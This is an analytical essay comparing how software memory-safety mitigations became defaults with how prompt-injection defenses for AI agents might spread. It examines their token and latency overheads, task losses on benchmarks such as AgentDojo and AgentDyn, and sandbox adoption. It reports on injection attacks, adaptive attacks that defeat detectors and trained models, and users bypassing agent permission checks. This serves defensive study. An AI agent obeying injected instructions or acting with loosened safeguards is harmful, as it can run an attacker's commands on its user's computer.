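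### Firmware

*Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu, Del Nin and colleagues, 2022) provides measurements over time for embedded devices, such as routers, cameras and network storage. The researchers collected 18,020 firmware images (the software that a device runs) from 38 vendors. They managed to unpack 10,685 of these and extracted about 3 million program files. For comparison, they ran the same checks on 34,000 files from Debian, a Linux distribution for ordinary computers.

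| Mitigation | Embedded devices | Debian |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 29.7% | 85.3% |
| Non-executable stack | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Position-independent programs | 11.6% | 94.0% |
| Length checks in common library functions | 22.5% | 55.6% |

Even the 29.7 percent figure for canaries overstates typical use. Two makers of network storage, Synology and QNAP, supplied more than half of the files and used canaries much more than most. Without those two companies' files, the share was 3.3 percent.

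Firmware updates rarely added canaries. Yu and colleagues followed about 280,000 files that appeared in more than one version of a device's firmware. Between the first and last versions, 438 files gained canaries, 284 lost them, and the other 99.7 percent did not change in this respect.

Most of these devices could have supported the mitigations, so the main explanation must be how their makers built the software. A Linux distribution such as Debian can set compiler options for thousands of packages at once. But a device maker often assembles its own system with an automated tool such as Buildroot, which did not fully support canaries until 2013, eight years after the standard Linux compiler did. Device makers also used versions of Buildroot that were, on average, five years old.

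Vendors also reused compiled files instead of rebuilding them. Only 8.9 percent of the files were unique, so each unique file appeared in about 11 firmware images on average. More than 8,000 files appeared in the products of two vendors. A file compiled without canaries lacks them in every image that includes it, until someone with the source code recompiles it.

The non-executable stack spread from almost no files before 2010 to nearly all files in recent firmware. Yu and colleagues attribute this largely to newer versions of the Linux kernel, including a 2016 change that removed an obstacle on MIPS, a type of processor common in routers. Device makers got this improvement when they moved to a newer kernel, but the average kernel was already more than five years old when they built it into a product.

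### Virtual reality headsets

Android has many mitigations on by default, and headset makers such as Meta (Quest) and ByteDance (Pico) build on modified versions of it. *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (Simhadri, Farrukh, et al., 2025) examined more than 300 versions of this firmware, released between 2019 and 2024. Phone makers must meet a list of Google's security requirements to have a device certified as Android-compatible, but headset makers do not have to.

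In mid-2019, the first Quest used two of the 17 kernel mitigations that the team checked, and by early 2021 it used six. Later models started with more. The number rose mostly when Meta moved a headset to a new version of Android, so Meta seems to have received many of these protections with the platform. The Pico headsets showed no improvement in the few versions available.

Protection could also get worse. The number of files without canaries on the Quest 2 stayed at around 300 until 2023, then jumped to about 1,000 in early 2024. Meta had added libraries to its preinstalled apps, and most of them lacked the usual mitigations. Meta removed many of these libraries in later updates. Android's defaults had not changed, but they did not apply to code that Meta built separately.

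Pico told the team that it receives the kernel from its chip supplier and cannot upgrade it without changing the hardware. It requires mitigations only in programs it considers high-risk, citing old code and the engineering work needed to change it. Simhadri and Farrukh could inspect the firmware but not test attacks on running headsets, so Pico may be right that some unprotected files pose little danger. Its answer still shows that a company may knowingly drop a platform's default when keeping it would take work.

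### Agents built on other companies' models

Many agent developers, like the companies that used Microsoft's compiler, get a defense from their supplier. They build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that are already trained to resist injections, so they only have to use a recent one. This training could therefore spread through third-party agents fairly quickly, much as canaries spread through Windows programs. Agents that run an old model on their owner's computer would be left without the newer training, much as files built with Visual Studio 6 lacked canaries.

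Containment and data-flow control do not come with the model. Somebody has to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, and a system like CaMeL or FIDES also needs labels and policies for each tool. On the platforms that businesses use to build agents, guardrails are often optional modules that each business has to enable. These defenses are more like the heap setting, unless the makers of popular frameworks turn them on by default.

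All eight agents in the forecast questions come from large companies that can change their own defaults, so the resulting dates will probably be too early for agents that businesses build on a platform or that people run themselves.

Open-source projects already contain many of the necessary controls. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects. In 148 of them, the model could run commands that might change the host computer. Of those 148, 93 percent had some form of approval or authorization, 70 percent had sandboxing or another kind of isolation, and 66 percent had permission controls.

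These are shares of projects whose code or documentation includes a control, whether or not it is on by default. Dai and colleagues also found that developers did not always apply a control to every way an agent could take the same action. For example, an agent might ask permission before deleting a file through the command line but not through a plug-in. Similarly, the protection in Cevik's programs was present in most files but missing from a few.

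Far fewer people seem to turn on optional controls. *AgentWorm* (2026) analyzes public settings files for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. Of 82 usable files, none enabled the sandbox and only 3 restricted which commands the agent could run, although 51 set up authentication for the component that receives messages. Many of the files were templates for others to copy, so their omissions could spread the way unprotected firmware files do.

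OpenClaw's developers have since changed the default. The agent has supported a sandbox since version 2026.1.5, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). From versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1, it automatically runs commands in the sandbox if the user has not configured one and the computer has the necessary software. If the version numbers are dates, as they appear to be, the change took less than three months. An agent may now use the sandbox even if its settings file does not mention it, so the count of zero in 82 does not show how those agents run today.

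The new default can help only people who install it. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of agents, cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet in late March 2026. More than 15,000 of them were vulnerable to known attacks that let an outsider run code. OpenClaw's design assumes that only the owner's computer can reach the agent, but people had exposed it deliberately, by misconfiguring it or by running it in the cloud. Nobody knows how many of these installations will receive updates. If their owners behave like router makers, old defaults will persist for years.

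Users can also weaken a maker's default. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public code repositories that contained settings for coding agents. In 165 of them (6.2 percent), the settings were written to approve a broad range of commands or tools in advance, which could let an agent run almost any program without asking.

This small share probably misses most of the weakening, because public repositories do not record what users choose when they start a session, such as bypassing Claude Code's permission checks. The sample also favored repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools. The study initially counted another kind of permission as dangerous, then removed it after finding that Claude Code's own rules excluded the dangerous uses. A settings file can therefore make an agent look either safer or less safe than it is.

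The most common problem Kapner and colleagues found was a failure to specify which version of an add-on tool to run. Of the 1,063 repositories that connected an agent to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections, 24.5 percent named at least one tool package without a version. The agent might then run a newer release that nobody had reviewed, including one that an attacker had tampered with. Specifying a version prevents this, but it also keeps the old code in place after its developer fixes a flaw. Many routers ran unprotected software for years for that reason.

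## Performance cost

A platform owner that turns on a defense by default slows down everyone's software, so the size of the slowdown matters. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues concluded in *SoK*, the 2013 conference version of their survey, that defenses slowing programs by more than roughly 10 percent tend not to spread widely. Some people in the industry wanted an average slowdown below 5 percent, and the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a contest for new defenses, reflected that view.

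Many agent defenses add far more overhead. CaMeL roughly triples the amount of text a model has to process and can make a task take around ten times as long. If the 10 percent threshold also applies to agents, such defenses will probably stay optional until somebody greatly reduces their overhead.

### The 10 percent threshold

The survey compares defenses by their overhead, the extra running time as a percentage of the original. Most of the figures come from each defense's developers, who tested on different machines, so small differences mean little.

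| Defense | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In wide use in 2013 | Compatibility problem listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes | Programs that generate code as they run |
| ASLR | 0% | 0% | Yes | Needs relocatable code |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes | None |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No | Error handling |
| Position-independent programs (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No | Needs relocatable code |
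| Control-flow integrity (2005 design) | 16% | 45% | No | Unprotected and shared libraries |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | No | None |
| SoftBound (bounds checking) | 67% | 150% | No | Unprotected libraries |

Taint tracking had an overhead above 100 percent.

Every defense in wide use had an average overhead of about zero, and the lowest overhead among the others was 5 percent, so a limit of 1 or 4 percent would fit these figures as well as 10 percent does. Szekeres and colleagues also write that only defenses with negligible overhead were adopted, which describes their data better than a 10 percent limit.

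Most of the high-overhead defenses also had compatibility problems, which could explain why they failed to spread. But two cases suggest that overhead matters by itself. Ordinary ASLR and position-independent programs both need code that can run at any address. Linux distributions generally adopted ordinary ASLR, which had no overhead, and avoided position-independent programs, which ran about 10 percent slower on 32-bit processors. Baggy Bounds Checking had no listed compatibility problem, and its 60 percent overhead is the most obvious reason nobody made it a default.

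Ubuntu's later decisions fit this explanation. It waited to turn on position-independent programs for 32-bit processors because of the slowdown. It eventually did so, which means 10 percent was not an absolute limit, though fewer people may have been using 32-bit machines by then.

Low performance overhead alone did not make shadow stacks a default. The survey's own shadow stack had an overhead of 5 percent and another version had less than 6.5 percent, yet shadow stacks were still opt-in or partial years later.

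The threshold is also somewhat circular, because the survey drew it from defenses that had already succeeded or failed. A platform owner that intends to ship a defense will have engineers work on making it faster, so low overhead can result from the decision to adopt a defense as well as motivate it. Cases from after 2013 are a better test. Noh and colleagues mention one from Firefox, which runs some of its code in a sandbox. Copying all of that code's output to safety before using it would have prevented a class of attack, but it caused a 10 percent slowdown, which was too large for the defense to be deployed. Memory tagging provides a few more cases.

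### How hardware changed the price

Non-executable memory barely slows programs down because the processor enforces it. It made instruction set randomization obsolete, because that defense stops the same injected code but is much slower.

In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues considered new hardware features unrealistic and compared only software defenses in the rest of their paper. Two years later Oracle introduced memory tagging in its processors. The performance overhead of a defense can therefore fall in ways specialists do not expect.

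With tagging on, the processor has to fetch and compare a tag every time a program uses tagged memory. In January 2026 Noh and colleagues published measurements of how this affects performance on real chips. They ran SPEC, a standard set of demanding programs, with and without tagging. The figures below are for the strict mode, in which the processor checks the tag before it completes the memory access.

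| Processor | Version of SPEC | Average slowdown | Slowest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 8, fastest core | 2006 | 56% | 6.64 times the normal time |
| Google Pixel 8, middle core | 2006 | 23% | 1.83 times |
| Google Pixel 8, smallest core | 2006 | 14% | 1.32 times |
| AmpereOne | 2006 | 10% | 1.43 times |
| AmpereOne | 2017 | 3% | 1.14 times |
| Apple M5 | 2017 | 2% | 1.12 times |

Apple's chip had the lowest overhead, and Apple is the only one of these companies that seems to have turned tagging on by default. This is weaker support for the threshold than it first appears. The Pixel could not run the 2017 programs, which need more memory, and AmpereOne's overhead was much higher on the older set. The fair comparison is therefore between Apple's 2 percent and AmpereOne's 3 percent, yet tagging was off by default on the AmpereOne machine. Control probably explains the difference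 in defaults better than overhead does, since Apple makes both the chip and the operating system, while Ampere makes only the chip.

A looser mode, which reports a mismatch after the access instead of stopping it, reduced the average overhead from 56 to 8 percent on the Pixel's fastest core, but only from 23 to 18 percent on the middle core.

Most of the large slowdowns look fixable. In strict mode, the Pixel's fastest core waits for one write's tag check to finish before it starts the next write. AmpereOne sometimes loses a shortcut that passes newly written data directly to a later read, and Ampere says its next chip fixes this. A flaw in how Linux handled tagging slowed Memcached, a common server program, by up to 40 percent, and a patch cut the slowdown to about 5 percent.

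Oracle's tagging hardware had also slowed the same kinds of programs, one of which took about five times as long to run. More than a decade later, some chips still have similar problems. Hardware did make tagging possible with little slowdown, but only on some processors and after several attempts.

### What agent defenses cost in tokens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. The number of tokens per task is therefore a rough measure of what a defense costs to run.

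*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compares five defenses on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, using 15 openly available models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware. The paper's own defense, also called CapLite, uses ordinary code to work out from the tool descriptions which details decide whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. It then blocks the action, or asks the user to confirm it, unless the user's request stated those details. The other two new defenses in the table, IPIGuard and DRIFT, plan the agent's tool calls in advance and check later calls against the plan.

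| Defense | Tokens per attempt | Multiple of undefended | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,000 | 1.0 | 56,000 |
| CapLite | 17,100 | 0.6 | 59,000 |
| DRIFT | 28,100 | 1.0 | 81,000 |
| Progent | 63,400 | 2.3 | 156,000 |
| IPIGuard | 60,500 | 2.2 | 169,000 |
| CaMeL | 93,700 | 3.3 | 344,000 |

The last column divides the tokens per attempt by the share of tasks each agent completed under attack. CapLite used fewer tokens per attempt than the undefended agent but slightly more per completed task, because it completed only 29 percent of tasks, compared with 50 percent for the undefended agent.

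The small models also made CaMeL's overhead look high. CaMeL depends on the model writing a working program, and one model failed to do so in 68 percent of attempts. CaMeL can prompt the model for up to ten repairs, each of which uses more tokens.

Tests on larger models, however, give a similar multiple. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo, compared with 2.60 million for Progent and 2.37 million for DRIFT. Three times the undefended token use is a reasonable estimate for CaMeL on office tasks, though one model in the next test used far more.

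### What they cost in waiting time

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured latency, the time from the user's request to the final result. The paper's own defense, also called AttriGuard, tests each tool call the agent proposes. It reruns that step with a version of the outside text in which another model has weakened anything that resembles an instruction. If the agent no longer makes the same call, the call probably came from an injection, so AttriGuard blocks it.

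| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Multiple | Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 s | 1.0 | 14.2 s | 1.0 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 10.1 s | 0.9 | 13.0 s | 0.9 |
| Spotlighting | 12.6 s | 1.1 | 14.7 s | 1.0 |
| MELON | 16.6 s | 1.4 | 29.5 s | 2.1 |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 s | 2.8 | 41.2 s | 2.9 |
| IPIGuard | 102.9 s | 9.0 | 51.5 s | 3.6 |
| CaMeL | 165.5 s | 14.4 | 105.4 s | 7.4 |

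The paper describes the latency of CaMeL and IPIGuard as one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times) above the undefended agent's, but its own measurements show 7 to 14 times for CaMeL and 4 to 9 times for IPIGuard.

Of the defenses in the table, only PromptGuard and spotlighting would meet a 10 percent limit on both models. Both defenses failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

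### Why tokens and latency disagree

CaMeL used about three times the tokens in one paper and took 7 to 14 times as long in the other. AttriGuard nearly tripled latency on Gemini but raised the token count by only 7 percent. The figures differ partly because of what the researchers counted. In the AttriGuard tests, He and colleagues timed the whole system but counted only the main agent's tokens, leaving out those used by AttriGuard's helper model. They also ran every test under attack. The undefended Gemini agent spent tokens carrying out the attacker's instructions, which made the defense's token overhead look smaller.

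Total token counts also combine input and output, though output usually takes much longer per token because a model produces it one token at a time but can process input largely in parallel. On Llama, CaMeL used 3.9 times as many input tokens and 6.9 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, and its latency was 7.4 times as high. On Gemini, it used 10.6 times the input and 28 times the output. The undefended agent's tokens were more than 90 percent input on both models, so a large increase in output can barely change the total.

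The gap was even wider for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a version of CaMeL increased input by 64 percent and multiplied output by about 35.

Running a defense at the same time as the agent can reduce the delay. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a detector alongside a web agent. The detector took 2 to 3 seconds per step and the agent took 5 to 8, so the detector used extra computing power without making the user wait. A defense that must finish before the agent can continue adds its full running time.

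Latency also depends on the provider, because limits on request rates inflate it. For this reason, *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defenses for agents' stored memories, reports token counts instead.

The most useful figures for a maker come from tasks without attacks, which make up most of an agent's work. *AgentSentry* (2026), which presents another defense based on rerunning steps, reports 2.2 times the latency and 2.5 times the tokens on such tasks. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a cheaper system for coding agents. It checks the operations that commands perform on the computer, such as opening a file or contacting a server, and calls a model only when no existing rule applies. It raised costs by 38 percent and the average time from 60 to 108 seconds. AgentSentinel, an earlier system of this kind, raised both by more than 350 percent.

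### A yearly bill

*AgentBouncer* also supplies a current price for a worked example. Its checks cost $0.0036 per coding task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which was 38 percent of the undefended cost. The undefended task therefore cost about $0.0036 / 0.38 = $0.0095. An agent doing 1,000 such tasks a day would do 365,000 a year:

- Without a defense: 365,000 × $0.0095 ≈ $3,500
- With three times the tokens: 3 × $3,500 ≈ $10,400
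- Extra cost: about $6,900 a year, or $19 a day

This assumes that input and output grow by the same proportion. Providers generally charge more for output, so a defense like CaMeL could cost more than three times as much.

The result also depends heavily on the model and the task. In the screen-operating test, CaMeL's additional models cost $5.40 for the 17 tasks, or about $0.32 each. At that rate, 1,000 tasks a day would add about $116,000 a year. However, the defended agent's score was based on five attempts per task, which may account for much of the cost.

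A business that relies on the agent can probably afford $6,900 a year. If customers on flat-rate subscriptions ran 10 million similar tasks a day, tripling the tokens would cost the agent's maker, which chooses the default, an extra $69 million a year. This gives makers a reason to offer an expensive defense as a paid option.

Makers do not seem to apply a strict 10 percent limit, though. The second model in Claude Code's auto mode must add some computation, but Anthropic still made auto mode the default. It probably saved many users time overall, because the agent no longer had to wait for a person's approval. A defense that replaces human approval can save time even if it adds more overhead than would be acceptable in a C program.

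### Possible substitutes for hardware support

Cheaper tokens would reduce the bill for defended and undefended agents alike, so a defense that triples token use would still triple the cost. Hardware support, by contrast, reduced the overhead itself, almost to zero in the case of non-executable memory. Lower prices also wouldn't shorten waiting time, and makers might spend the savings on longer tasks instead of defenses. Still, a tenfold fall in prices would cut the $69 million in the example to $6.9 million, which a maker might accept.

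Moving checks out of the model and into ordinary software is closer to what hardware did. In the *AgentBouncer* tests, a coding task involved an average of about 28,000 decisions about whether to allow an operation. Asking a model about each one would have cost about $13 and taken 25 hours. A list of 60 rules settled 97 percent of them, and reusing the model's earlier answers settled nearly all the rest. The model decided the remaining eight or so, at a cost of $0.004.

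Rules alone were not enough, however. When the researchers removed the model and blocked everything the rules did not allow, every attack failed, but the agent completed only 8 percent of its tasks instead of 73 percent. The full system completed as many tasks as the undefended agent but let 11 percent of attacks through. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, found a similar pattern in the overhead of jailbreak defenses. Simple rule checks added the least, and methods that process a request several times added the most.

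Training a model to resist injections most closely resembles hardware support in cost, because the maker pays for it once and each task then costs about as much as before. Even a small amount of training can help. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes a method that adds a few specially trained tokens before the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. On one benchmark, this reduced the success rate of attacks against a small Llama model from 29.6 to 2.7 percent, at almost no running cost. Attacks that a program had optimized still succeeded 37.5 percent of the time, down from 94.7 percent.

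Training, though, only makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions, whereas a processor with non-executable memory does not run injected code however cleverly the attacker writes it. He and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of standard attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, but 25 percent of adaptive ones did. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra resist injections better, but they are not guaranteed to block them.

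Performance overhead is therefore unlikely to delay the use of model training as a defense, but it is a serious obstacle to data-flow control. Better training could slow the adoption of data-flow control further. If training makes successful attacks rare, makers may see little reason to accept the overhead of a system like CaMeL, even though its guarantee is stronger. Similarly, non-executable memory made instruction set randomization unnecessary by stopping the same attack with less overhead.

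## Compatibility with existing programs and tasks

A defense with almost no overhead can still stay optional if it breaks software people already use. Szekeres and colleagues say that avoiding false alarms, such as unnecessary crashes, is "a very strict requirement" for any practical defense against memory corruption. A false alarm from an agent defense prevents the agent from completing a legitimate task, but rarely causes a crash.

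### Source, binary and modular compatibility

A defense has source compatibility if developers can use it without editing their source code by hand. CCured, which adds bounds checks to C programs, is not source compatible because programmers have to annotate their code. According to Szekeres and colleagues, most industry experts consider such work impractical, since even a little effort per program adds up to too much across all the programs in use.

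Binary compatibility means that a protected program still works with unmodified compiled libraries. CCured lacks this too. It stores each pointer together with the limits of the object it points to, which makes the pointer larger and shifts whatever comes after it in memory. An old library that receives this data will look for values in the wrong places. Developers can't always solve this by rebuilding the library, because Windows, for example, protects its system libraries against changes.

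A defense supports modules if a developer can protect each file of a program separately. This is difficult with data space randomization, which encrypts a program's variables with different keys. Any variables that the same pointer might reach must share a key, and finding them requires analyzing the whole program, including its libraries. The technique's designers proposed partially analyzing each file and completing the analysis when the program loads.

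### The programs that DEP broke

DEP worked with most programs unchanged, but it broke those that generate code while running. A web browser, for example, translates a page's JavaScript into machine instructions, writes them to memory as data, and then runs them. An attacker who injects code also writes instructions to memory as data and then runs them, and the processor can't distinguish the two cases.

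Windows already had a function that a program could call to mark memory as executable. Microsoft's *Just follow the rules and nobody gets hurt* (2003) explains that leaving out the call made no difference on ordinary PC processors, which would run anything they could read, but that the same program would fail on processors that supported DEP. Microsoft published this warning nine months before it released DEP. It repeated the warning in *Part 3*, a guide to the memory protection in Windows XP Service Pack 2, for developers whose programs generated code or ran it from the stack or heap.

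Developers could add the missing call to programs they still maintained, but many old programs had no one maintaining them. Microsoft therefore left most other companies' programs outside DEP by default, using the opt-in mode described earlier. Microsoft's *How to Configure Memory Protection in Windows XP SP2* describes how users who wanted more protection could turn DEP on for everything except the programs they listed, so one incompatible program no longer meant leaving the others unprotected. Cevik credits these settings with resolving the compatibility problem.

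Libraries complicated the exceptions. Microsoft's *Appendix F*, part of its rules for secure development, explains that a developer marks the main program as compatible with DEP and that the developers of its libraries have to coordinate with whoever wrote that program, so a single outdated library could keep a program from opting in. Microsoft later added functions that let a program turn on DEP while running, partly to help programs that used an older version of a Microsoft library (Microsoft's *New NX APIs added to Windows Vista SP1*).

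Even a browser that followed the rules was not fully protected. Szekeres and colleagues point out that generated code must be in writable memory briefly, and an attacker might alter it then.

### PointGuard

The compiler proposed in *PointGuard* (Cowan, Beattie and colleagues, 2003) had no comparable way to exempt the code it broke. It encrypts pointers in memory and decrypts each one only when the program loads it into the processor, so an attacker who overwrites a pointer without knowing the key can't control where it will point.

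An old library built without PointGuard might fill in a record that includes the address of a file name, and it would store that address unencrypted. When the protected program loads the address, it decrypts the value anyway, gets a meaningless number and probably crashes. If the library instead reads a record with an encrypted pointer, it uses the pointer without decrypting it and probably crashes too.

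PointGuard also had a security flaw. It used one key for all pointers, so an attacker who could read a single encrypted pointer and knew its true value could work out the key. But Szekeres and colleagues attribute PointGuard's failure mainly to its incompatibility with both existing source code and existing binaries. The developers of an open-source operating system could have rebuilt all its libraries, but that would have solved only the binary incompatibility.

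Windows XP Service Pack 2 introduced a limited version of the idea, the optional pointer encoding described earlier, which uses a method similar to PointGuard's. Programmers choose which pointers to encode, so old libraries never receive encoded pointers they can't use, but any pointer left unencoded remains unprotected.

### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot do

Most agent defenses are fairly easy to install. Wang and colleagues classified 41 published defenses by how much of the agent a developer must change. Twenty-two attach to the agent from outside, eight change the structure of the prompt, four replace the model, and seven require a major redesign, such as splitting the agent into two models.

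Preserving the agent's abilities is harder. By the same survey's count, 34 of the 41 defenses can't support tasks where the agent must decide what to do based on something it reads during the task. The 34 appear to include five that can support such tasks with a person's help.

Following a project's setup file is a typical example. An ordinary coding agent opens the file, finds the commands and runs them. CaMeL has to write its program before anything opens the file, so the best it could do is something like this:

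```
guide = read_file("SETUP")
commands = ask_quarantined_model("List the setup commands", guide)
run_commands(commands)
```

1. The privileged model has seen only the user's request. It can plan to read the file, but it can't name the commands.
2. The quarantined model reads the file and returns the commands as text. It has no tools, so it can't run them.
3. The interpreter tags that text as untrusted, because the file came from outside.
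4. The last line passes untrusted text to a tool that can do almost anything, so a sensible policy blocks it.

If CaMeL's policy allowed a call that runs commands from the setup file, anyone who had tampered with the file could run any command on the user's computer. Letting the privileged model read the file and write a new plan would create the same danger. CaMeL can therefore refuse the task, ask the user, or give up its security guarantee.

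A fixed plan can still handle a good deal of uncertainty. It can include conditions, such as asking for approval if an invoice exceeds $500, and it can leave blanks for an amount or a date. It fails when the content the agent reads requires actions the planner did not foresee.

### Losses on open-ended tasks

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 such tasks among the 97 in AgentDojo, the benchmark that made CaMeL look practical. In February 2026 they published a benchmark of 60 tasks set in a simulated shop, a code-sharing site and everyday life. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a source other than the user. In one, a bank responds to a payment by emailing a one-time password, so the agent has to open the inbox even though the user never mentioned email.

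The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack, and how often a standard attack succeeded against the GPT-4o agent.

| Defense | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Attack success, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 58.3% | 56.7% | 27.2% |
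| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every defense that kept the attack success rate on GPT-4o below 5 percent also lost at least 40 percent of the tasks on that model. Tool Filter chooses tools based on the user's request and removes the rest, so the agent in the bank example couldn't open the inbox. The two strict detectors failed because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

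Meta SecAlign, the specially trained model, did better, completing 55.0 percent of the tasks, and 9.0 percent of attacks on it succeeded. The Llama model it is based on completed only 10.0 percent of the tasks. Injection training alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, so the two models probably also differed in how well they handled the benchmark's tools.

CaMeL's score of zero probably makes its design look worse than it is. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask completed fewer tasks, so the result applies to agents working unattended. A better planner could also anticipate some of the surprises, such as a one-time password. CaMeL also needs policies written for each environment, and some of the failures may have occurred because its policies didn't suit the new tasks.

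The results also conflict with the survey's classification. Wang and colleagues list spotlighting among the defenses that can't support tasks of this kind, yet it barely reduced the agents' task completion here. Progent and DRIFT are among the seven they say can, but both prevented agents from completing a large share of the tasks. In the survey's own experiment, Progent's utility fell below 30 percent. The count of 34 in 41 comes from reading the designs, so it is weaker evidence than the tests.

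### CaMeL on more predictable tasks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 57 AgentDojo tasks, most of which suit a fixed plan. It compared ten defenses on five models, using a program that adapted its attacks to each defense. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, with at most 1.8 percent of these attacks succeeding on any model. It also caused the largest drop in legitimate tasks completed on four of the five models. On the fifth, GPT-5.4-mini, PIGuard caused a larger drop.

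The figures below are the percentages of tasks completed without an attack, first with no defense and then with CaMeL.

| Model | All 57 tasks | Slack (21 tasks) | Travel (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 to 26.3 | 76.2 to 28.6 | 65.0 to 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 to 28.1 | 81.0 to 23.8 | 60.0 to 25.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 to 40.4 | 95.2 to 23.8 | 55.0 to 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 to 52.6 | 95.2 to 42.9 | 70.0 to 70.0 |
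| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 to 38.6 | 95.2 to 19.0 | 80.0 to 60.0 |

In tests by Ma and colleagues, the share of completed tasks fell on average from 73 to 37 percent. CaMeL's designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, reported a loss of only seven percentage points on the same benchmark. Ma and colleagues used mostly small, cheap models and left out the office workspace, which has 40 of the benchmark's 97 tasks.

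The travel and Slack columns suggest that CaMeL loses tasks for two separate reasons. In 13 of the 20 travel tasks, the user's request specifies everything the agent has to do. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL completed as many travel tasks as the undefended agent. With the two oldest models, it lost most of them, perhaps because those models wrote faulty programs, and better models should lose fewer tasks this way. None of the Slack requests specifies everything, and CaMeL lost more than half of those tasks with every model. Better programming alone seems unlikely to recover them.

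### Whether looser rules recover the lost tasks

The benchmarks may exaggerate the problem with these designs. Every task in AgentDyn requires a change of plan, and nobody knows what share of tasks in ordinary use do. If it were a tenth, a defense that failed only on those tasks would fail on a tenth of the agent's tasks. The share is probably higher for coding agents, which constantly decide what to do next from error messages and test results.

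Researchers also dispute whether the existing tests are fair. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose not to compare their trained defense, RETA, with CaMeL. They argue that some benchmark tasks make an injection harmless to any agent with a fixed plan, while others take away information that such an agent needs.

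DRIFT is less rigid than CaMeL because it lets a model approve departures from the initial plan. This helps explain why it kept more than half of the AgentDyn tasks on all three models in the table. But an attacker can try to persuade the model that approves these departures. On the AgentDojo tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded against DRIFT at least twice as often as the standard attack on every model, though never more than 9 percent of the time.

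ROPE, a newer design from some of the same researchers as *AutoDojo*, has no fixed plan. It traces the source of each sensitive detail in a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks the call if the detail came from untrusted content. Ma and colleagues ran it on the 60 AgentDyn tasks with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the number of completed tasks from 28 to 26 and the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1 to 2.9 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced completed tasks from 22 to 15 and the attack success rate from 50.5 to 0.7 percent.

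These are the most encouraging results for data-flow control so far, but they come from ROPE's designers. Under attack, the Gemini agent completed 12.3 percent of tasks with ROPE and 30.2 percent without it. CapLite, which follows a similar rule, reduced the number of tasks agents completed by about two-fifths in the previous section's tests. The ROPE results show that agents can still complete some open-ended tasks when a defense tracks untrusted data, but no independent group has yet shown that the loss is small enough for such a defense to be on by default.

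Training still disrupts the fewest tasks. On AgentDojo, RETA lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 61.9 to 60.8 percent on one small model and from 48.5 to 45.4 percent on another. In some of the remaining failures, as with CaMeL, the model refused to use outside data even when the user's request depended on it.

### Exceptions, strict modes and approval prompts

Agent makers can make exceptions for incompatible tasks, much as Microsoft did for programs that were incompatible with Data Execution Prevention (DEP). Claude Code already does this when it retries a failed command outside its sandbox, and users do it when they approve a group of commands in advance. But a DEP exception applied to one known program, whose developer could eventually fix it, while an exception for a tool that runs commands also applies to any commands the agent later takes from a setup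 file.

The tasks that most need exceptions also seem to be the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues found that the standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases when the user let outside content determine the action, and in 43.3 percent when the request specified everything. The 87.5 percent figure comes from only 24 cases, but the pattern is plausible because an agent already following instructions from a file has little basis for rejecting an injected one.

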